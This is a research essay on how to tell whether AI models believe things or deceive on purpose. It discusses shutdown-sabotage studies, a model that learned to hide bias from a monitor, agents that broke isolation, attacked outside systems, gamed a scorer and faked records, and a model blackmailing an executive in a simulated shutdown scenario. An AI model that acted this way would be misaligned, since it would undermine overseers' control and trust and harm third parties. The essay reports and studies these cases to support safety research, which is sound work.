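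Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Randomness, Not Representation* that such answers depend heavily on the format of the questions. When they let a model express no preference between lives in different countries, the differences largely disappeared. A forced choice can make a slight preference, or a habit of wording, look like a firm ranking.

The critics' result undermines particular rankings more than it undermines the finding of coherence, since random answers would produce many preference cycles. But a model could give coherent answers by consistently predicting what a certain sort of person would choose, and the fitted utility is only one of the planner–reward pairs that would explain those answers. The evidence would be stronger if the same utilities predicted what an agent does while carrying out a task, when nobody is asking about its values.

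### Reflexes and strategies

A deception detector is a method, often a probe, for flagging when a model is deceiving someone on purpose. Smith and colleagues argue that establishing whether a detector works requires transcripts known to be deceptive or honest. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Labelling a transcript therefore requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals.

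Smith and colleagues adapt a classification of deception from research on animals:

| Level | Example | What would change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | A stick insect looks like a twig | Nothing, because the insect cannot stop |
| Conditioned | An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened | Removing the cue |
| Complex | A poker player bluffs so that an opponent will fold | Changing what the player thinks the opponent believes |

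A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden could be at either of the last two levels. It may expect its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, a learned response is the more likely explanation.

Deceptive intent is harder to establish in a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025 to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it may have acquired a reflex for describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a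 reflex, because the task was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could show which it was.

An investigator can run the same test on an agent that claims to have reviewed files it skipped. They can tell the agent that a program will compare its report with the log, and see whether it stops making the false claim.

However, a reflex can have more than one trigger. If training penalised false reports whenever the prompt mentioned a check, an agent could learn to report truthfully whenever it saw the word "check", without considering what anyone would find out. The investigator would need to convey the same information in several ways, for example by leaving the checking program in a folder for the agent to find.

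Some apparent lies are better explained as attempts to follow instructions. Smith and colleagues examined a prompt that asks a dangerous biology question, says that the right answer will help the user build a weapon, and allows only a one-letter reply. A wrong letter looks like a lie told to prevent harm. But the model Gemma 3 27B often went on to explain that its answer was meant to disrupt the user's plan, which would defeat the purpose of a lie. It was probably trying to refuse while obeying the format. Smith and colleagues add that it may instead have intended to deceive but been unable to suppress its usual disclaimer.

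### The shutdown case

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of mathematics problems, warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished, and asked them to allow the shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. They may have wanted to keep running for their own sake, or they may have put the assigned problems ahead of the conflicting instruction. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) changed the instructions to investigate this behaviour.

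Rajamanoharan and Nanda read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if the problems remained unfinished, Gemini stopped resisting, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

A strong desire to survive should not vanish when someone clarifies the instructions, so the result favours the second explanation. The model could still have a weak desire to survive that a clear order overrides. Palisade later reported that some models interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to, so the second explanation may not hold for every model.

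Whether a model acted out of confusion or deliberate subversion affects what its developer should do. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action is not enough to show that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had benign reasons for it. A simple text filter may stop a confused model from repeating the action. A model deliberately subverting its developer will get around the filter, so the developer will need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

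### Ways round the labelling problem

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a written plan to mislead someone is usually clear evidence of deception. Smith and colleagues consider labels based on such plans sound for the models they studied, which struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. But a researcher who relies on written plans will label every unwritten deception as honest, and a detector that had only learned to recognise words about lying would get a perfect score against those labels. Later models may also do more of their reasoning internally, or learn to keep incriminating plans out of their text.

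A researcher could instead look for any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. The researcher would then not need to know the model's goal, but would still need to know what it believes. Suppose developers train a model to give a wrong answer whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may believe that the answer is wrong, or it may have come to believe that the right answer is different for Alice.

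Training a model to have a known goal is difficult for the same reason as implanting a belief. Training rewards actions, so rewarding lies may produce a reflex rather than an intention to deceive. Models trained to lie often confess as soon as someone asks, which suggests the lie was not very strategic. Researchers can train models not to confess, but then they can't rely on the models' answers to check whether the training worked.

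One solution is to choose a secret that affects other behaviour. Smith and colleagues describe models that researchers trained to believe that the user was a man or a woman, and never to reveal this. The belief still influenced the models' answers on other subjects. A hidden goal could similarly be detectable from which tasks an agent does carefully.

Agents give investigators more evidence than chatbots do, because they act as well as talk. When a chatbot contradicts itself, investigators have two statements and no reason to treat one rather than the other as its real belief. If an agent reports that a file is safe and then avoids opening it, they also have an action that the statement does not explain. But behaviour in real tasks also has more possible causes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which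 agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and classifies 25 of them as involving both overreach and deception. METR scores overreach by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task, so someone must judge what the agent knew before using the case as a labelled example.

A detector developed on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but Smith and colleagues point out that nobody could verify this without confirmed cases of strategic deception to test it on.

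Strategic deception may also not correspond to any single internal state. It has been compared to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may contain no representation of a discovered attack. Each one comes out of a separate search through possible moves. If a model's lies arose similarly, an interpretationist could still truly describe the model as deceptive, but a probe would have no common state to find.

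### What the OpenAI agents wanted

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a test of hacking skills that was meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had impossible tasks. The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's early account, reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automatic scorer worked.

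A false belief explains why the agents took such an interest in the scorer. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would search their records and fail anyone who had cheated. METR understands that OpenAI had not included this check. Learning more about the scorer was therefore a sensible way for the agents to try to pass, though an observer who assumed that they understood the test would expect them to submit the answers and stop.

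The same belief accounts for the agents' attempts to falsify their own records. METR found faked results in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the most serious exceptions was an agent that submitted harmful code with a misleading description. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer. This looks like more than a conditioned response, because they chose methods to suit what they thought the scorer would examine.

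These conclusions depend heavily on the agents' written reasoning. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its investigators also could not run the internal model responsible for most of the activity, so they could not test whether it would still pursue the attack after being told that the scorer ignored its records. According to The Decoder, METR had already called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produces them.

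Understanding the scorer was also only a means to some other end. The agents may ultimately have wanted a high score, wanted their tasks to count as complete, or had no aim beyond continuing what they had started. All three fit what METR found, but they would lead to different behaviour in a job with no scorer.

### What the Claude models believed

Anthropic's Claude models also gained access to real outside systems during hacking tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revised this account, saying that the company should not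 have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

During one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. The original model had clearly made that judgment in only 1% of its steps, while it attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in 27%.

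Some of this gap is reasonable, because the copies had not been told that they had no internet access. If a model starts out 99% confident that everything is simulated, and then sees something four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, it should still give only a 4% chance that the internet is real. But five independent signs of that strength should raise the chance to 91%. Mythos 5 avoided this conclusion by treating realistic details as signs of an elaborate simulation. Anthropic calls the model's reasoning biased, and notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may have taught its models to assume they are in one.

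Anthropic also edited the record of the incident and let the model continue from there. When the model was about to commit to a harmful plan and the edits added clearer signs that the target was a real system, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead with the plan in about 45% of runs, with or without the clearer signs. Anthropic takes this as evidence that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model.

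The result also fits a model that proceeds unless it is nearly certain that the target is real. If the signs raised its confidence from 10% to 60%, they would change what it wrote but not what it did. Still, the model does not seem completely indifferent to whether the target is real, because it always abandoned its original route when the edited record stated outright that the system was on the public internet, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one instead.

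The model's answers were inconsistent. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary follow-ups and 27% of those described as private. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew its admission 56% of the time and said it was certain that everything was simulated. Anthropic argues that, since the answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report. That follows if the model's belief stayed the same, but being asked to justify itself may have changed that belief or led the model to form one for the first time.

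Tools for reading activations suggested that Mythos 5 had some unspoken doubt about whether its surroundings were simulated. In 44 of the 234 steps in which the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, a tool that describes activations in words indicated that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up details. Elsewhere, the tool described the model as building a justification for continuing. At the time, the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the tool may only have been describing that text.

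Part of the behaviour may come from habit rather than any settled belief. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when the model read it immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it.

Similar edits had different effects on the other two models that Anthropic studied closely:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
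| Internal research model | None | Backed off in 5.5% of runs |
| | Its reasoning begins by stating that the target is real | Backed off in every run |
| | Its reasoning begins by stating that the target is simulated | Never backed off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the target in about 69% of runs |
| | Further evidence that the target is a real company | About 67% |
| | A notice on the target that access is not permitted | About 23%, nearly always only to read data |
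| | An instruction that access is prohibited | Never |

The research model's behaviour seems to have depended on whether it thought the target was real. When Anthropic gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it used the command in every run within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that it had no independent wish to attack other systems. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, and its actions depended on whether it thought it had permission. But a notice forbidding access is also an order, so the drop may show obedience rather than a change of belief. Anthropic writes that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

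Later models raise the same question about goals. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The results therefore reveal little about what either model would do if it believed real people could be hurt.

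The UK government's AI Security Institute had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behaviour whenever a model can recognise that it is being tested. To tell them apart, investigators would need tests that the models mistake for real work, or a way to change whatever internal state represents that a test is under way.

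## Whether one believer persists across contexts

"It believes the review is complete" has a definite meaning only if we know what "it" refers to. This is seldom in doubt for a person. But a company may run one trained model in thousands of conversations at once, and the model may write "the review is complete" in one and "the review is not complete" in another. An investigator looking for a single belief might conclude that the model has no determinate belief about the review. Alternatively, there may be two believers, each with a definite belief.

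Some of the evidence in the previous section depends on whether different copies of a model are the same believer. To judge whether Claude Mythos 5 should have recognised a real system, Anthropic asked other copies of the model about each clue. Their answers show what the same believer thought only if the believer is the model rather than an individual copy.

### The candidates

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the main candidates for the believer. The trained model, meaning its architecture and weights, is the obvious one, because developers name it, test it and release it. But its weights stay the same throughout a conversation, even when a user gives it news. It also behaves so differently in different conversations that no coherent set of beliefs and desires predicts all of its behaviour.

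If a running instance is the model running on a particular piece of hardware, a single conversation may have several subjects, because it can move from a server in New York to one in Texas. Each server also handles many conversations at once. Philosophers therefore tend to prefer a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses.

A conversation thread can outlast a virtual instance. Some services use one model for easy questions and another for hard ones within the same conversation. The instance ends when the model changes, but the thread continues because the next model receives the text so far.

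A character is a recognisable set of beliefs, values and manners that a model adopts, such as those of a helpful assistant. A model can adopt several characters within a single conversation and use the same character across millions of conversations.

### Role-play

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has argued that much of what language models do is role-play. A model trained on the writing of many people can continue a text as a physician or a Shakespearean villain, depending on the prompt. On this view, when a model writes "I believe the review is complete", it is producing a line that suits the character. An actor who plays Hamlet on Friday and Macbeth on Saturday has not changed his mind, and contradictions between a model's conversations may be no more puzzling. *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) considers what this implies for consciousness, given that one can see such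 agents as "mere" imitations of human behaviour.

An actor, however, has beliefs of his own, and Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, doubt that a language model has anything comparable behind its characters. They imagine two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing a ruthless queen and a bard in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Callum can predict the queen's next remark from her desire for order at court, but Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the queen predict the same remark, so there is no need to count the characters as two more minds. The players' own beliefs and desires also explain what happens when somebody steps out of character.

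Keeling and Street argue that a language model has no counterpart to Roberta, because its output outside the usual exchange between a user and an assistant can be hard to explain in psychological terms. They conclude that the character plausibly has the beliefs and that the model only produces the character. Their conclusion relies on interpretationism, which they assume for the sake of argument, and on early evidence about how models behave outside conversations. A model that kept an accurate record of the facts while speaking for a deluded character would look more like Roberta.

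Another objection to the role-play account is that some characters are more persistent than it suggests. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. In one model, four directions in activation space accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In all three models, the main direction ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon, and the default assistant was near the teacher end.

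Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a single mind might consist of the mechanisms that produce one such character wherever it appears. This would require characters to have natural boundaries, for which they have only partial evidence. One mind could also believe a piece of news in one conversation and its negation in another, if two users told it different things. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person having different beliefs at different times. But people usually remember some of what they used to think, while the separate conversations share no memories.

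### Conversation threads

Chalmers argues that the things we talk to are "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads", and attributes quasi-beliefs to them. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart. Machines around the world implement the cart, but shoppers can treat it as one thing. Threads also fit his requirement that the subject persist through a conversation and have reasonably coherent beliefs and desires.

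The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion. Each step is a separate computation, which may run in a different city, and he thinks only the written record connects them. He compares this to a doctor who takes over a patient and reads the previous doctor's notes, which does not turn one doctor into the other. Keeling and Street answer that two copies of one model are more like a doctor and an exact duplicate with the same memories.

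Beckmann and Butlin add that the steps share intermediate results as well as the text. The model stores these results as it processes each token, and later tokens use them. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. If another server takes over, it can rebuild nearly the same results by running the same weights on the same text.

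This reply supports virtual instances better than threads, because a different model can't use the stored results. Suppose a model has written "His hunger" and plans to end the line with "rabbit". If another model takes over, it can read the two words but not the plan, and may end the line with "habit". If the first model has registered that four files are unread but hasn't written this down, the second might never register it. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models in this way probably contains two minds, one after the other.

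Congdon (2025) complains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of conversations and neglects experience. That omission matters for working out who, if anyone, is conscious, but less for working out whose beliefs predict the next action.

Simon Goldstein, who defends a form of interpretationism with Harvey Lederman, also holds that there is roughly one agent per conversation. In a comment on a post by pauldfr, he traces much talk of role-play to "a misguided attempt to find a single set of beliefs and desires" for a whole model. He argues that an agent's beliefs are real if the best theory of its behaviour includes them, just as tectonic plates are real if the best theory of geology includes them. pauldfr replies that geologists also infer that plates are causes, whereas someone can interpret behaviour without inferring that beliefs are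 causes.

A model's character can also change drastically within a single conversation. If a user keeps asking about the model's experience, an ordinary assistant can gradually turn into a character, which Chalmers calls "Aura", that claims to be conscious. Attributing one set of desires to the model throughout the conversation then predicts its behaviour poorly. Beckmann and Butlin consider treating the assistant and Aura as two subjects, but Aura would then begin its existence with access to everything the assistant had stored. They compare the change to that of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but people usually consider him the same person.

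In a small experiment, researchers edited the internal states a model had stored during its earlier turns as the character Aura, but left the text unchanged. When asked "who are you?", the model answered "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten without the edit, and called itself a language model every time with it. The character's persistence therefore depends partly on internal states outside the transcript.

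### Truth representations that change during a conversation

If the believer changes with the context, a probe for truth might give different readings before and after the change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. They then trained a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

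When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers, their first probe began to classify wrong answers as right. The probe may have been tracking the answer that the model was supposed to give, so they trained new probes on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions.

Next, they replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it praises chakras, which some traditions regard as centres of spiritual energy, and ends up describing itself as a god. The table shows how often Gemma gave the answers the researchers counted as correct.

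| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system it is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Its consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The new probes showed a similar pattern. They still classified general facts correctly, but reversed their classifications of questions about the conversation's topic. The correct answers to the consciousness questions are disputable, but the chakra questions were meant to be less ambiguous.

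The probe still worked on general facts, so it had not simply broken. The model may have come to represent the claims about chakras as true. Or the probe may track what the current speaker would accept. For general facts that is usually the truth, because people who believe in chakras also know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

Role-play seems to explain much of the change. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed, which settled beliefs would not normally do. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect on the readings, and one about a conscious language model had much less effect than the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think role-play is a better explanation than a change in the model's underlying knowledge, but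 they did not identify a steadier record of the truth behind the role, which a Roberta would have.

By contrast, Beckmann and Butlin report that the study of models playing historical figures, discussed earlier, found that convincing role-play left truth representations largely intact. Those representations may change more when the model seems to have made a claim itself in conversation than when it is assigned a role, but nobody has compared the two directly.

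The same intervention can also have different effects in different contexts. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing Gemma's activations in one direction made it more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After a conversation about chakras, the same push made it more likely to answer "no". The effect was more consistent for questions about consciousness. Investigators who establish what a signal does in one context therefore have to check it in others. However, the study covered only a few conversations, and its main probes read activations after the answer, so they could not show what had produced it.

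### Beliefs supplied by a prompt

A prompt can supply a belief as well as a role. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to adopt claims from a marked part of its prompt, and tested it with claims that its weights did not contain, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The tests asked for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital and an estimate of the city's elevation. The original model sometimes went along with such claims too, but nearly always said that they came from the prompt.

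To test how firmly the model held a claim, Sutradhar and Roger had a user ask whether it was sure, and then say that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model kept the claim in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model kept it in 47%. The trained model's rate rose to 55% after they also rewarded it for using claims without mentioning the prompt.

The trained models' middle layers seldom pointed towards words such as "false", and did so least inside the marked part of the prompt. When a false statement was marked, the ten words those layers pointed to most strongly included an average of almost zero such words, compared with between 0.31 and 0.34 when the same statement was unmarked. The same weights therefore treated the same sentence differently depending on whether it was marked.

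If the trained model believed that New York City was in the Himalayas, it did so only within a particular conversation. Its weights contained only a general disposition to accept whatever appeared in the marked place. But some of these results may not reflect belief. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claims in about 90% of cases but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%, so it was mostly following the text it had been given.

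Claims about the model's own situation had less effect. In a simulated company, the larger model could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It did so in 13 of 120 runs with no added claim, and in 8 of 120 when the marked text said the deployment was real. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believed such statements, because they could not tell from behaviour alone whether it believed what it was told or was only going along with it.

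### Pretending, lying and changing one's mind

Researchers often elicit examples of deception by giving a model a role to play, which adds to the labelling problem. Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt from the honesty test MASK that casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents under the White House. After a breach, the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and added stage directions about snapping to attention. Under the test's rules, this answer counts as dishonest.

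The model may have been writing fiction for a user who knew it was fiction. Gemini often guessed that the author of such prompts was an AI safety researcher when asked what job the author probably had, and it almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues caution that asking whether a prompt is realistic may make the model suspect that it isn't. Whether anyone intended to deceive also depends on whose intentions are meant. The guard intends to deceive the president, but the conversation's assistant may not intend to deceive anybody.

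A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that a statement that looks like a lie is sincere. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. A researcher who assumed it still believed it was Gemini would label its answers as lies. But it was very difficult to talk Gemini out of this identity without convincing evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's training). Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If Gemini were only obeying, the two instructions should have had similar effects, so Smith and colleagues think that the plain statement really changed its belief.

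### One contradiction under four subjects

Suppose the same model runs in two conversations, each containing a log that shows four unread files. In one, the instructions give it the role of a contractor who never misses a deadline, and it writes "The review is complete". In the other, it has no such role and writes "The review is not complete". Both sentences could also appear in a single conversation, where the model writes the first, the user cancels the role, and the model then writes the second.

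| Subject | Two separate conversations | One conversation, with the part cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Inconsistency if it believes both statements, pretence if it believes only the second | The same, because the weights have not changed |
| Character | Disagreement between the contractor and the assistant, or a lie by the contractor | The same, because one character has replaced the other |
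| Running instance | Disagreement between two instances, or pretence by the one playing the contractor | Change of mind or the end of a pretence, unless the service switched models |
| Conversation thread | Disagreement between two threads, or pretence in the one with the contractor | Change of mind or the end of a pretence, even if the service switched models |

Choosing a subject rules out some of these descriptions, but it leaves open whether the first statement was sincere. An investigator could give the agent playing the contractor a task that depends on one of the skipped files. If the agent opens the file first, it probably knew that the review was incomplete. If it relies on an assumption about the file's contents, it may have believed its report. Opening the file suggests that the contractor was lying if the character is the subject, and either pretence or a lie if the subject is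 one of the others.

All four rows are compatible with the same predictions, because what the agent writes next depends on the weights and the text, whatever we count as the believer. But that choice affects which evidence to combine. If the believer is the thread, the second conversation shows what another believer concluded from the same log, so it is only indirect evidence about what the first one believed.

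### Fragmented belief

People contradict themselves too, and we seldom conclude that they are two people. In 1982 David Lewis wrote that he had once thought Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were in fragments. Each was consistent and guided him in some situations, but none contained all three claims. Once he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

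Lewis's fragments belonged to one believer partly because they could be brought together and used to correct one another. Investigators can test for this within a conversation by showing an agent its two conflicting statements and seeing whether it settles on one and then acts on it. Contradictory answers in one long conversation may therefore be fragments of a single subject's beliefs. Corrections made in one conversation normally don't carry over to another. Someone could paste both statements into a third conversation, but the answer there would not change what the agents in the first two went on to do. If a service carried notes from one conversation to the next, the case for a single believer would be stronger.

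Treating each conversation as a separate subject removes the apparent indeterminacy when two conversations disagree. But dividing subjects more finely can always remove contradictions. If every sentence had its own believer, no believer would contradict itself, but knowing what one believed would not help predict what the next believed. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman therefore look for subjects that have coherent beliefs without being too finely divided. That standard may not give a single answer, since a conversation in which the model becomes Aura is more coherent as two subjects and more continuous as one.

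A good choice of subject also does not settle disputes about behaviour within a single conversation. The agent that skipped four files and reported a full review did both in one run, with one model and no change of character. People can agree that this run is the subject and still disagree about whether it was mistaken, deceptive or repeating a habit.
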